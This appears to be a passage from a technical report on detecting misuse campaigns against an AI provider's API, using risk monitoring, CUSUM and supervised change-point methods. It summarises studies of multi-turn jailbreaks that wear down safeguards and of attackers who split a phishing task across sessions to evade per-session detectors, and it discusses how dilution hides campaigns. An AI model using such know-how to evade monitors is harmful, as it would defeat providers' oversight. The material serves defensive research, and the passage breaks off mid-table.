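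Because L tracks the average since monitoring began, a long quiet period can delay the alarm. Suppose 0.1% of the first 100,000 requests are harmful and the share then rises to 1%. The overall average reaches 0.2% only after another 12,500 requests, even if every request is labelled. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) addresses this by also calculating confidence intervals backwards from the latest observation. Its detector raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals no longer overlap. The detector has a guaranteed average run length, and its delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the rise in risk, so halving the rise makes detection take about four times as long.

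### Using a model to supply some of the labels

The main cost of monitoring risk is the labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by having a second model label most of the data. They then use a small set of true labels to correct the model's errors. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

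risk = (model's estimate on the unlabelled data) + (true risk on the labelled data − model's estimate on the same labelled data)

Suppose a model judges 4% of 10,000 requests harmful. Reviewers check a separate random sample of 200 and find 3% harmful, while the model judges 5% of that sample harmful. The corrected estimate is 4% + 3% − 5% = 2%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the model is poor. A better model makes the estimate less variable, which allows an earlier alarm.

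The gains in their experiments were modest. In one, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. With one true label and 15 model-made labels per step, the method raised an alarm at about step 500. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the true labels, raised one at about step 530. In an image experiment, the delay between the risk passing the limit and the alarm fell from about 200 steps to 160, while a method with no true labels raised no alarm in the time available. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. Under one version of the method, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest.

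### What risk could mean for misuse

For an AI provider, the simplest measure of risk is the share of requests that break its usage rules. Each request has a loss of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, or a value in between if the provider wants to account for severity. The misuse classifier's error rate is less suitable, because it would not rise during a campaign whose requests the classifier flagged correctly.

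To measure the share of harmful requests, a provider has to keep labelling samples of current traffic for as long as the system operates. The samples must include requests that the classifier did not flag, or the measurement will cover only the kinds of harm the classifier already detects. Labelled past incidents cannot replace these new labels, though they could help train a model that produces some of them. A provider cannot label text that it does not keep or has agreed not to read.

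Pinterest has measured harm in a similar way every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. A language model labels a sample of the content, and people check some of its decisions. Typical samples are 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect relative changes of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

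Labelling errors matter most when harm is rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labelling model wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless views as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Benign drift can therefore raise the measured risk when the true risk has not changed, for example when a new customer sends harmless requests that the model tends to misjudge. Zhang and colleagues' correction deals with this only if the true labels come from the same current traffic.

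A campaign may also be too small to affect the overall share. On a platform as busy as the one Nixon and colleagues studied, a random sample of 100,000 requests a day would contain only about six from a campaign that sent 1,000. If 0.1% of the other requests broke the rules, the sample would also contain about 100 of those, and that number would typically vary by about 10 from day to day by chance. Pinterest samples risky-looking items more often, which raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11. It then corrects for the extra sampling in its estimate. A provider could do the same, but the gain would depend on how well its risk scores pick out the campaign's requests.

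### Labelling when the traffic changes

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proposes combining the two approaches. A change in the inputs prompts the monitor to request more labels, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. The inputs alone are not enough because shifts of similar size can either raise or lower a model's error rate. In one of Cao's examples, a model trained on Californian census data to predict income was applied to Washington, DC and South Dakota, where the inputs had shifted by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

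Reacting to the inputs helps because the monitor doesn't have to wait for the next label. A monitor that labels one observation in every 100 may wait 99 rounds after a change before it sees any evidence of harm. Cao proves that, when false alarms are tightly controlled, any schedule based only on past labels has a worst-case wait of at least about 1/b rounds, where b here is the share of observations labelled in normal conditions. In tests on two census tasks with harmful input shifts, the best of three such schedules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the method that reacted to the inputs. The difference was greatest when labels were scarcest.

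However, the monitor requests many labels during benign shifts. In DC, where the model had improved, it requested more than 99.7% of all labels, compared with a normal budget of 1% or less. The method also fails when harm rises without any change in the inputs. In the hardest such test, it missed the change in all 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 rounds. Adding a schedule based on past labels reduced the misses to 49.

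This suggests that a provider should use an untargeted detector to decide when reviewers look at the traffic. In the flag-rate example, the original CUSUM reaches its threshold after about 335 requests during a campaign, with about 17 of them flagged. With the new customer, it takes about 1,670 requests, with about 50 flagged. In a stream of 1,000 requests a day, reading 17 flagged requests should be much quicker than waiting two more days to rule out a harmless customer from the flag rate. This approach would work only if the reviewers could tell a campaign's requests from a novelist's research.

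## Training a detector on marked events

The methods for ignoring a nuisance change require a description of harmful and harmless traffic in advance. Stuetzle and colleagues instead use examples, assuming that somebody has marked the events of interest in past data. In a 2009 paper they had used such marks only to evaluate detectors, and they reasoned that the marks should also help to design one.

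### From marked data to scores

The training data are observations x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, where y is 1 for an observation from an event and 0 for one from a quiet period. A classifier trained on these pairs gives each new observation a score s, which should be high if the observation resembles past events. The score stream has only one variable, however many the original stream has, and it should rise when an event begins. The scores should change little if the data change in a way that does not make them look more like past events.

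A provider might use each observation to summarise an hour of traffic, recording the number of requests, the share that the misuse classifier flags and the share from new accounts. Investigators would mark the hours when a known campaign was running. The trained detector might then give a high score to a rise in flags from new accounts and a low score to a similar rise from one established customer.

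This classifier assesses whether an hour of traffic resembles a campaign. One of its inputs is the flags from the misuse classifier, which assesses whether individual requests are harmful. The new classifier needs labels only for training, whereas the risk monitors need fresh labels for as long as they run.

### Two ways to detect a rise

The simpler of Stuetzle and colleagues' two detection streams is the average score in the current window minus the average score in the reference window:

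d_dif(T) = (1/C) · Σ_current sᵢ − (1/R) · Σ_reference sᵢ

The second comes from a likelihood ratio. Let p₀ be the distribution of observations in quiescent periods and p₁ the distribution during events, and suppose for now that observations are independent. One hypothesis is that all the data in both windows come from p₀. The other is that the reference window comes from p₀ and the current window from p₁. Both hypotheses treat the reference window identically, so its terms cancel, leaving

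λ = Π_current p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)

Nobody needs to know p₀ or p₁ to calculate this ratio, because Bayes' rule expresses it through the probability that an observation belongs to an event:

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = [p(y=1|x) / p(y=0|x)] · [p(y=0) / p(y=1)]

The score s is an estimate of p(y=1|x). Taking logarithms and adding over the current window gives

log λ = Σ_current log(sᵢ/(1−sᵢ)) + C · log(p(y=0)/p(y=1))

The last term is the same for every window, so dropping it only moves the threshold. What remains is the second detection stream:

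d_lik(T) = Σ_current log(sᵢ/(1−sᵢ))

Each term is the log-odds of a score. A score of 0.5 adds nothing, 0.9 adds 2.2 and 0.1 subtracts 2.2. Twenty scores of 0.6 add 8.1 in total, slightly more than the 7.8 from two scores of 0.98.

The same log-odds can drive a CUSUM, which needs log g(x)/f(x) at each step, where f and g correspond to p₀ and p₁. Here the constant log(p(y=0)/p(y=1)) can't be dropped, because the CUSUM is floored at zero and shifting every step by a constant would change how it behaves. If 1% of the training observations came from events, the constant is 4.6 per step. In a simulation, *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) ran a CUSUM on ratios that a neural network had learned from samples of data before and after a change. With enough training data, it came very close to one that used the true distributions.

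*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM of log-odds within single conversations to detect attackers who wear down a model's safeguards over several turns. It subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations from each turn's log-odds, so the steps average zero in harmless use, whereas the exact CUSUM's steps would average less than zero. This difference should matter little in conversations of about five turns, but it would matter a great deal in a stream of millions of requests, because without a negative average step the average run length grows only with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially.

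### Recent change or present state

The two streams differ most when scores rise slowly. Suppose a provider uses hourly observations with C = 24 and R = 168, and the score rises from its normal 0.2 to 0.3 during a campaign.

If the campaign starts abruptly, d_dif climbs to 0.1 within a day. It then falls as the campaign's hours enter the reference window, and returns to zero after eight days even if the campaign continues. If the score rises evenly over ten weeks, d_dif never exceeds 0.006, because the centres of the two windows are only 96 hours apart and the score changes little in that time.

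Under the same conditions, d_lik starts at 24 · log(0.2/0.8) = −33 and ends at 24 · log(0.3/0.7) = −20, whether the rise took one night or ten weeks. With a threshold of −25, the detector would catch both campaigns and stay in alarm until they ended. If a new harmless customer permanently raised the score to 0.3, the detector would also stay in alarm until somebody retrained the classifier or moved the threshold, but d_dif would return to zero after eight days.

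So slow drift and slow campaigns both show up in d_lik but not in d_dif. Training on marked events helps only where benign drift doesn't change the scores. Since both streams use the same scores, a provider could, with little extra computation, run d_dif to detect sudden onsets and d_lik, with a stricter threshold, to detect slow ones.

When a campaign ends, d_lik falls, but d_dif turns negative and stays low for about a week, which could hide a second campaign that begins in that time. Stuetzle and colleagues assume that a person takes over after an alarm and follows the event until it ends. The early fall in d_dif therefore matters less, as long as the first alarm comes in time.

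### An event with the same mean and variance

The first experiment in *Targeted Event Detection* uses an event that doesn't change the mean or variance of the data. Quiescent observations come from a standard Gaussian. Event observations come in equal shares from two narrower Gaussians, centred at −0.9 and 0.9, each with a variance of 0.19. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, but the observations now cluster around two values instead of one.

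The targeted detector used d_lik over 20 observations and calculated scores from the true distributions. The untargeted detector used the Kolmogorov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the sample and that of quiescent data. The tolerance window was also 20 observations long.

The targeted detector did much better than both the untargeted detector and the random alarms of the "monkey". The untargeted detector was only slightly better than random alarms at very low false alarm rates, and worse at moderate ones.

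This is partly because the Kolmogorov test is weak here. The two cumulative distributions differ by at most about 0.10, whereas a sample of 20 quiescent observations shows a gap of 0.29 or more by chance about 5% of the time.

This alone would not make the test worse than random, since it can partly tell the distributions apart. The other cause is that successive windows share 19 of their 20 observations, so if the detection stream is well below the threshold at the onset, it will probably stay there throughout the tolerance window. Random alarms get 20 independent chances, which gives them a hit rate of 18% at a false alarm rate of 1% and 88% at 10%. Stuetzle and colleagues checked this explanation by drawing fresh data for each of the 20 comparisons. The Kolmogorov test then beat random alarms at every false alarm rate.

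A windowed detector may be more useful than random alarms even with a lower hit rate. It tends to stay above its threshold for hours at a time, so it raises far fewer separate false alarms at the same false alarm rate.

The targeted detector had several advantages that a provider would lack. Its scores were the best possible because Stuetzle and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of both distributions. The observations were independent, the quiescent distribution never drifted, and every event had the same distribution from its first observation. The experiment therefore shows how much targeting can gain when the classifier is right, but not how many marked events are needed to train one.

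### Objects in noisy images

The second set of experiments did train a classifier, using very few examples. The data were a stream of 100 × 100 pixel images filled with Gaussian noise of variance 1. An event was the presence of a pyramid of bright pixels, with an average intensity of 3, that could appear anywhere and move between images.

In practice, a person would draw a box around each object. Stuetzle and colleagues automated this step to collect 10 event boxes of 10 × 10 pixels, and added 10,000 quiescent boxes. They used the boxes to train a Fisher discriminant, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. To score a new image, the detector applied the classifier to all 8,281 possible boxes and kept the highest score. The untargeted detector compared each pixel in the current image with the same pixel in the previous ten images, and used the largest difference as its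 score.

With no other objects in the stream, the targeted detector was perfect to within the simulation's precision, and beat the untargeted one. Stuetzle and colleagues then added uninteresting objects, which were inverted pyramids with dark pixels in place of bright ones. These came and went so often that more than four-fifths of the comparisons included one appearing or disappearing. The targeted detector stayed close to perfect, but the untargeted one got worse. Raising the intensity of the objects from 3 to 5 helped the untargeted detector only at high false alarm rates, presumably because the uninteresting objects also became easier to see.

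For a provider, an image could correspond to an hour of traffic and a box to one account's requests in that hour. The marks would have to identify the accounts as well as the hours. Using the highest score instead of the average would prevent thousands of ordinary accounts from masking one suspicious account.

Ten marked campaigns may not be enough. The interesting objects all had the same shape and the examples differed only in their noise, whereas ten campaigns by different actors, for different purposes, would have much less in common. The signal was also very strong within a box containing an object, where the pixels add up to about 300 and noise changes that total by only about 10.

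The uninteresting objects were also easy to ignore. A classifier that adds up weighted pixels and has learned to detect a bright pyramid gives a dark one an even lower score than plain noise. A bright object of a slightly different shape would be a closer match to the novelists' forum. The image experiments also set the current and tolerance windows to a single image. Stuetzle and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they chose it to avoid modelling how objects move during an event.

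### What change detection adds to a good classifier

Change detection is useful when each request supplies only weak evidence of a campaign. If a classifier could reliably recognise a campaign from one request, a provider could raise an alarm at the first high score, and waiting for more evidence would only delay it.

For example, with the mixture of two Gaussians and half the training data from events, even a perfect classifier never scores an observation above 0.65, so no cut-off on individual scores would work reliably. But an observation from an event adds 0.19 to the log-odds on average and a quiescent one subtracts 0.28, so over 20 observations d_lik averages about +3.8 during an event and −5.6 in a quiescent period.

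Evans and G'Sell (2020), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, tested the idea on records of 5,720 feverish children in Vietnam, 30% of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on the symptoms and blood counts of 1,000 patients. Given one patient with dengue and one without, it scored the patient with dengue higher about 80% of the time, which is too unreliable for confident diagnosis. They then resampled the remaining patients to simulate an outbreak that raised the share with dengue to 68%. With an average run length of 500 patients between false alarms, a CUSUM using the classifier's scores detected the outbreak after about 26 patients, compared with about 12 for a CUSUM using the true diagnoses. Turning the scores into yes-or-no predictions made detection slower, because such predictions don't distinguish a borderline case from a clear one.

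But the outbreak was large. By the CUSUM delay formula, a campaign that raised the share of suspicious requests from 0.1% to 0.6% would take about fifty times as many observations to detect as the outbreak, even with perfect labels.

This kind of change also calls for a different sum. The derivation of d_lik compares a current window that comes entirely from events with one that comes entirely from quiescent periods. That fits hourly summaries, since a whole hour can have one label. It fits individual requests badly, because most requests during a campaign still come from harmless customers. If the share of event-type requests rises from a to b, and each type of request keeps its usual distribution, Evans and G'Sell's likelihood ratio for one request is

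(b/a − (1−b)/(1−a)) · s + (1−b)/(1−a)

With a = 0.1% and b = 0.6%, a request with a score near 1 adds log 6 = 1.79 to the total, and one with a score near 0 subtracts only 0.005.

For example, suppose a campaign sends five of the 1,000 requests in a window, one other request is of the same type, and the rest are ordinary. These six requests each have log-odds of 6.9, while the ordinary ones average −9.2 with a standard deviation of 2. The campaign raises d_lik by about 80, but chance differences between windows have a standard deviation of about 65, mostly from variation among the ordinary requests. Evans and G'Sell's sum rises by only 9, but its standard deviation is about 2, so the campaign is much easier to distinguish from chance variation.

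Their method depends on both types of request continuing to look as they did in training. In simulations with two groups of points and an average of 500 observations before a false alarm, it detected a rise in one group's share after 29 observations if the groups stayed in place. It took 70 if the groups also moved closer together at the change, 184 if they merged, and 541 if they moved past each other, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm. A general test for any change in the scores took 64, 92 and 177 observations in the same three cases. A provider whose attackers change their methods might therefore want to run a general test on the scores as well.

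Adding up evidence can also protect against isolated high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors which score a conversation token by token often raise false alarms when a few sensitive terms appear in harmless text. Requiring several tokens to support the same conclusion raised the share of harmful cases caught by about 36% relative to strong alternatives, at the same 1% false positive rate. Summing log-odds gives only partial protection, because a single score of 0.999999 adds 13.8, as much as 34 scores of 0.6. Yan and colleagues cap each turn's contribution at 13.8.

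Removing the CUSUM raised false positives from 7.9% to 13.8% of harmless conversations. But the system also caught more attacks, 93.8% compared with 88.7%, and raised its alarms about 0.4 turns earlier. Without a comparison at equal false positive rates, it is hard to say how much the CUSUM improved the system overall.

A sum of scores can fail altogether if the requests are harmful only in combination. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studied users who split a harmful task, such as building a phishing site, into harmless-looking parts and request each one in a separate session. When a detector assessed each session separately, 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. A detector that assessed the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions together caught 72.0%. The paper's own detector, which keeps a list of the parts each user has obtained,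 caught 75.0%. Isak and Dressman argue that a single running score is unsuited to such attacks because the importance of one part depends on the others.

Summing log-odds can also cause the opposite error, because it treats every request as independent evidence. A harmless batch job of 1,000 nearly identical requests, each with a score of 0.6, would add 405 to the total, even though the thousandth request provides almost no information beyond the first.

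### A label for every observation

Stuetzle and colleagues' method needs a label for every training observation, so an incident report that gives only an onset date is not enough. Investigators also have to establish when the campaign ended and, if the observations are individual requests or accounts, which ones belonged to it.

These are state labels, which describe what was happening at each moment, whereas an onset label marks only when the campaign began. A classifier trained on state labels learns what a campaign looks like on average, which may differ from how it looks at the start. A three-week campaign, like the one with the stolen API key, lasts 504 hours, and its first day is less than 5% of that. If the attacker spent that day testing the key and the rest using it heavily, the classifier would mainly learn to recognise heavy use. It could label nearly all of the 504 hours correctly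 and still miss the first day, which matters most for early detection. A provider could reduce this problem by giving the early hours more weight in training or by leaving out the later ones.

In *Learning to Detect Adverse Traffic Events from Noisily Labeled Data* (2007), Šingliar and Hauskrecht met the same problem with accidents on highways around Pittsburgh. They labelled every five-minute reading between the logged start and end of an accident as an event. As they point out, a detector can learn to recognise either the short period when speeds fall or the longer traffic jam that follows, and only the first allows early detection. That period is so short that an error in the logged start time easily puts the label outside it. At the site they used for training, the logged times were 2.2 minutes late on average, but the standard deviation was more than 43 minutes. Over false alarm rates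 of up to 1%, moving the labels to where the sensor data changed reduced the average detection time from about 68 minutes to 55 at that site, and by 5% to 18% at three others.

Automatic labelling can supply state labels with little human effort, but it may mark the wrong state. Yan and colleagues used three classifiers to label each turn of a conversation by whether the model's reply was harmful, so the early turns of an attack, before the model complies, are mostly labelled harmless. To raise alarms earlier, their system also simulates how the conversation might continue. On average, alarms came 1.11 turns before the first harmful reply with this simulation and 0.53 turns before it without.

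State labels also make a small set of incidents look larger than it is. The 504 hours of one campaign are 504 event observations, but they share one attacker and one period of background traffic. If a new model was launched or a large customer joined in the same three weeks, the classifier could learn to recognise that change instead. It would then separate the marked hours from the rest almost perfectly but be useless for detecting the next campaign. Including quiescent hours from just before the onset and just after the end would help, because much of the background traffic should be the same.

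## Other ways to learn from labelled change points

Stuetzle and colleagues' classifier needs a label for every observation, which an incident file may not contain. Other methods can learn from the date of a change, a range of dates that contains one, or an investigator's yes-or-no answers. Some learn which measurements matter, one learns the whole change test, and others mainly adjust a standard detector's sensitivity. Most of the evidence comes from sensor recordings and DNA data, so applying these methods to API traffic is an extrapolation.

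### Learning which differences matter

A two-window detector must measure how much the data in its two windows differ, and a simple distance gives every measurement equal weight. In *Learning Sinkhorn divergences for supervised change point detection*, Ahad, Dyer and colleagues (2022) use labelled change points to learn better weights.

Their distance comes from optimal transport, which treats the observations in each window as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one set of piles into the other. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from observation xᵢ to observation yⱼ, the cost is:

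W(X, Y) = min over P of [ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖L(xᵢ − yⱼ)‖² − γ · entropy(P) ]

The entropy term makes the calculation faster and more stable. The matrix L stretches some measurements and shrinks others, and it is the part that the method learns. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects the cost so that identical windows score zero:

S(X, Y) = W(X, Y) − ½W(X, X) − ½W(Y, Y)

Each labelled change supplies two stretches of data from before it and two from after. Stretches from the same side should be close together, and stretches from opposite sides should be far apart. A triplet consists of a stretch X, a similar stretch Xˢ from the same side and a dissimilar stretch Xᵈ from the other side. Training adjusts L to reduce the sum, over all triplets, of

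max(0, c − [S(X, Xᵈ) − S(X, Xˢ)])

A triplet adds nothing to this sum once the dissimilar stretch is further away than the similar one by at least the margin c.

For example, suppose each stretch contains one observation with two measurements, the number of requests and the flagged share, on comparable scales. Two stretches from before an onset differ by 3 in requests, because one covers a weekend, and by 0.1 in flagged share. A stretch from after the onset differs from the first of these by 1 in both measurements. With equal weights, the squared distance is 9.01 for the weekend and 2 for the onset, so the weekend looks like the bigger change. If L multiplies the number of requests by 0.1, the squared distances become 0.10 and 1.01, so the onset's is about ten times the weekend's. With c = 1, the triplet's loss falls from 8.01 to 0.09.

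In their main tests, Ahad and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. One dataset tracks honeybees during their waggle dance and labels the points where the dance moves from one stage to another. Trained on 15 labelled changes, the method reached an AUC of 0.682 on recordings not used in training. The same divergence without learned weights scored 0.556, and the best other method scored 0.632. The method gained almost nothing on two datasets with very brief changes, because it needs changes that last long enough to supply data from both sides.

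In another test, closer to a provider's problem, the labelled changes affected only two of 50 measurements. The other 48 rose and fell steadily, and their reversals were not labelled. The unweighted divergence scored 0.331, worse than guessing, presumably because a steady slope makes any two neighbouring windows differ. Learned weights raised the score to 0.672. Without the other 48 measurements the method scored 0.843, so the learned weights only partly offset their effect.

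The triplets come only from data near labelled changes, so the weights can learn to ignore a weekend close to an onset but not a product launch three months later. Ahad and colleagues suggest adding false alarms as further examples of similar stretches. A provider should have plenty of these, since every alarm that investigators dismiss would be one.

### Training a network as the change test

In *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning*, Li, Fearnhead and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to do the whole test. Each training example is a sequence of n observations, labelled by whether it contains a change.

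They chose neural networks because a simple one can reproduce a standard test for a change in the average. That test splits the sequence at every possible point, calculates a scaled difference between the averages on the two sides, and reports a change if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Statisticians also call this test CUSUM, but it uses the complete sequence, whereas Page's CUSUM keeps a running total. For a sequence of n values, a network with one hidden layer of 2n − 2 units can do the same calculation, with one unit for a rise and one for a fall at each split. With enough examples, the trained network should do about as well as the standard test or better.

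Li and colleagues prove a limit on the share of new sequences that the network misclassifies. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

n·e^(−nB²/8) + C·√[(n² log n · log N + log(1/δ))/N]

Here N is the number of training examples, B is the smallest size of change relative to the noise, and C is an unspecified constant. The first term limits the standard test's error, and the second accounts for the extra error from learning from a limited number of examples. The second term suggests that N should be well above n² log n, or about 46,000 for sequences of 100 observations, but in simulations 100 to 1,000 examples were enough. The network matched the standard test when the noise was independent and Gaussian, and beat it when the noise was correlated or had frequent extreme values.

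The simulated examples came from simple statistical models. For each sequence with a change, a program picked a random position and size for the change and added noise. Half of the examples had no change. A larger experiment used 10,000 sequences, some with changes in average, variance or slope, and others with a steady slope that counted as "no change". The network classified 87% of sequences correctly when the changes were weak and 97% when they were strong, compared with 88% and 93% for a method that chose among standard tests. So a network can learn to treat a steady trend as harmless if its examples include such trends.

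Li and colleagues also trained a network on 4,875 segments of movement data from six people, and it classified 96% of the test segments correctly. They drew 15 segments around each switch between activities, so the 2,430 segments that contained a change came from only 162 switches. A provider may have far fewer than 162 campaigns of any one type.

Inserting artificial campaigns into quiet traffic could provide more training examples. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for data that contain almost no changes, but they say simulating reliable examples from a real dataset remains an unsolved problem. Their guarantee also assumes that new sequences come from the same distribution as the training examples, so for a network trained on artificial campaigns, it would cover only artificial campaigns. In simulations, networks trained with one type of noise still worked well with others. This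 is encouraging for handling changes in background traffic, but it is little evidence that the networks would detect attackers who change their methods.

Half of the simulated sequences contained a change, but onsets in API traffic are rare. If one window in 1,000 contained an onset and the network misclassified 4% of windows of each kind, it would raise about 40 false alarms for every onset it caught. Giving false alarms more weight in training would reduce their number, but the network would then miss more onsets. A provider could run the network on a stream by applying it repeatedly to the latest n observations. Li and colleagues also propose this, but do not establish what it would guarantee about false alarms or delay.

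### Labels that cover a range of dates

Suppose investigators know that a campaign's accounts opened on 3 March and that the first clearly harmful request came on 10 March. They would have to guess the onset date for a method that requires one, but the label "one change between 3 and 10 March" is correct whichever of those days the campaign started.

*Labeled Optimal Partitioning* (Hocking and Srivastava, 2020) uses labels that each cover a range of the data and specify either exactly one change or none. Data outside the labelled ranges may contain any number of changes. *Introduction to supervised changepoint detection* (Hocking) also describes a label for "at least one change". That label would often be safer for API traffic, because a harmless change may well fall in the same week as the start of a misuse campaign.

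These labels can teach a detector how sensitive to be. A common method divides a series into segments, each with its own average m, and minimises

Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)² + λ · (number of changes)

The penalty λ determines how much a change must improve the fit before the method includes it. For each labelled series, Hocking finds the range of penalties that produces change points contradicting the fewest labels. A model then learns to predict a suitable penalty from features of a series, such as its length and variance. Training the model requires several series with similar patterns of signal and noise. For a provider, these might be the traffic of different customers.

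A learned penalty sets how large a change must be for a detector to report it, but it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones of the same size. If a measurement rises by Δ halfway through 40 days, and there is no noise, adding a change point there reduces the squared error by 10Δ². If a campaign raises the measurement by 2 in one customer's traffic, and a harmless change raises it by 1 in another's, the reductions are 40 and 10, so any penalty between 10 and 40 keeps the campaign and ignores the harmless change. If the harmless change is larger, no single penalty can keep the campaign and ignore the harmless change. A learned penalty would probably work better on a score stream, where a classifier has already reduced the effect of harmless changes.

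Labeled Optimal Partitioning, or LOPART, goes further by requiring the detected changes to match the labels. For each point in the series, the algorithm finds the best position for the most recent change before it, skipping any position that would contradict a label. In one example with 100 observations, LOPART matched both labels, while the ordinary method missed a small step inside a range labelled "one change" and put two changes around an outlier in a range labelled "no change".

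Hocking and Srivastava tested LOPART on 413 series of DNA data from tumours, each with 2 to 12 labels. They used half of the labels in each series as constraints and checked the results against the other half, then swapped the halves. With the best penalty for each series, LOPART made fewer errors than the ordinary method on the held-out labels in 6% of the tests and the same number in the other 94%. With predicted penalties, its accuracy was 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points higher. Binding labels guarantee the right answer inside the labelled ranges, but these tests show that they help only a little elsewhere.

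LOPART cannot raise live alarms, because it needs the whole series. A provider could run it on old traffic to estimate more precisely when a campaign began within the investigators' range, then use the result to train an online detector. But LOPART would choose the change that best fits the data, which might be a product launch in the same week rather than the start of the campaign.

*Supervised Change-Point Detection with Dimension Reduction, Applied to Physiological Signals* (Truong and Oudre, 2022) presents a method that learns a weight for each measurement from a few signals in which an expert has marked approximate segments. The method pushes many of the weights to zero. On movement signals from healthy people and neurological patients, this supervision markedly improved accuracy. The approach looks attractive for detecting misuse because it can learn which measurements matter without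 exact dates.

### Asking investigators about doubtful changes

Investigators have limited time to label more changes. In *A Semi-supervised Interactive Algorithm for Change Point Detection*, Cao, Seeuws and colleagues try to ask only the most useful questions. An untargeted detector first proposes candidate changes. A second model then learns what ordinary moments look like from the rest of the series, using the difference between the data just before and just after each moment.

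The program shows the user the most uncertain candidate change. If the user confirms the change and gives its date, the program removes the surrounding data from the examples of normal behaviour. If the user rejects it, the program adds that data to the examples, so the model also learns from harmless changes. The program retrains the model after every ten answers.

The untargeted detector had an F1 score of 0.697 on the honeybee recordings. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of changes found with the share of detections that are correct. The score rose to 0.898 once the program had asked users as many questions as the recording had true changes, which was between 15 and 28. When users confirmed changes without saying when they happened, the program reached similar accuracy but needed more questions.

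These scores partly reflect the user's own answers, because Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on the same recordings the user had labelled. The program still beat a simpler procedure that only corrected the first detector's mistakes by hand, so it learned something beyond the individual answers. Cao and colleagues did not test whether what it learned would help on a new recording, or what would happen if the user made mistakes. They also suspect a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a change the first detector misses becomes an example of normal behaviour, so the program never presents it to the user for labelling.

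Bertolasi, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *MuRAL-CPD*, ask the easier question of whether a change lies within a short window. Their method looks for changes at several timescales and uses the answers to adjust only the weight of each timescale and the alarm threshold, a total of seven numbers for the honeybee data. In their comparisons, the method started less accurate than Cao and colleagues' but improved faster.

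Even with so few numbers to learn, the method overfitted when it began adjusting them after the first two answers, and it missed many more changes for a while. Bertolasi and colleagues therefore wait for ten answers before the first adjustment. The method could learn that campaigns develop over days and batch jobs over hours, but not that campaigns involve new accounts and batch jobs don't.

### How few incidents are enough

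Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, test whether archived incidents are more useful than a complicated unsupervised model. They train a small neural network on the first half of each monitoring dataset, with a label for every time step as in Stuetzle and colleagues' method, and test it on the second half. Across five datasets and six measures of accuracy, the network averaged 54.7 points, compared with 47.1 for the best unsupervised method.

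The network did particularly well on a dataset whose first half contained only seven incidents. In another test, it learned from only the first 10% of one dataset, which contained 12 incidents, and still matched or beat complicated unsupervised models. Results would probably be worse for misuse, because the training and test incidents came from the same monitored system, whereas different attackers may have little in common. The study also measures how well a model recognises abnormal periods, which is easier than detecting their onset quickly.

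The table compares the methods, with Stuetzle and colleagues' for reference.

| Method | What it learns | Label | Online? | What it would need from misuse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuetzle and colleagues | A score for each observation | Event or quiescent, for every observation | Yes | The start and end of each campaign |
| Ahad and colleagues | Weights for measurements | Date of each change | Yes, once the later window fills | Accurate onset dates and campaigns that last |
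| Li and colleagues | The whole change test | Change or no change, for each sequence | Proposed only | Hundreds of examples, real or realistically simulated |
| Hocking | A penalty for each series | Ranges with or without a change | No | Several similar series, with harmless changes smaller than campaigns |
| Hocking and Srivastava | Change points that fit the labels | Exactly one change or none in a range | No | Full logs of past periods and ranges with no other change |
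| Truong and Oudre | Weights for measurements | Rough, partial marking by an expert | Applied to recorded signals | A few incidents with approximate dates |
| Cao and colleagues | What ordinary moments look like | Answers about candidates, preferably with dates | Tested offline only | Reliable answers and a first detector that notices onsets |
| Bertolasi and colleagues | Weights for timescales, and a threshold | Yes or no, for short windows | No | At least ten answers, and campaigns with a distinctive size or timescale |
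| Zhong and colleagues | A score for each time step | Event or normal, for every time step | Yes, in a forward-only version | Probably more than seven incidents that resemble future ones |

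## Watching requests, accounts or the whole stream

A provider can apply these methods to single requests, to each account or to all of its traffic at once. A campaign that is obvious in one account's traffic can be invisible in the total. But watching each account separately takes far more detectors than watching the total, and each detector can raise false alarms.

### Dilution

Suppose a misuse classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and 25% of a campaign's requests. In one day, the campaign sends 200 requests through an account that also sends 1,000 harmless ones. The classifier flags about 60 of the account's requests, 10 of them harmless and 50 from the campaign. If all 1,200 had been harmless, it would have flagged about 12, so the campaign adds about 48 flags.

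The table shows how clearly those 48 flags would stand out if the same 200 requests were mixed with different amounts of harmless traffic.

| Unit | Harmless requests | Flags expected without a campaign | Standard deviation | Excess of 48, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
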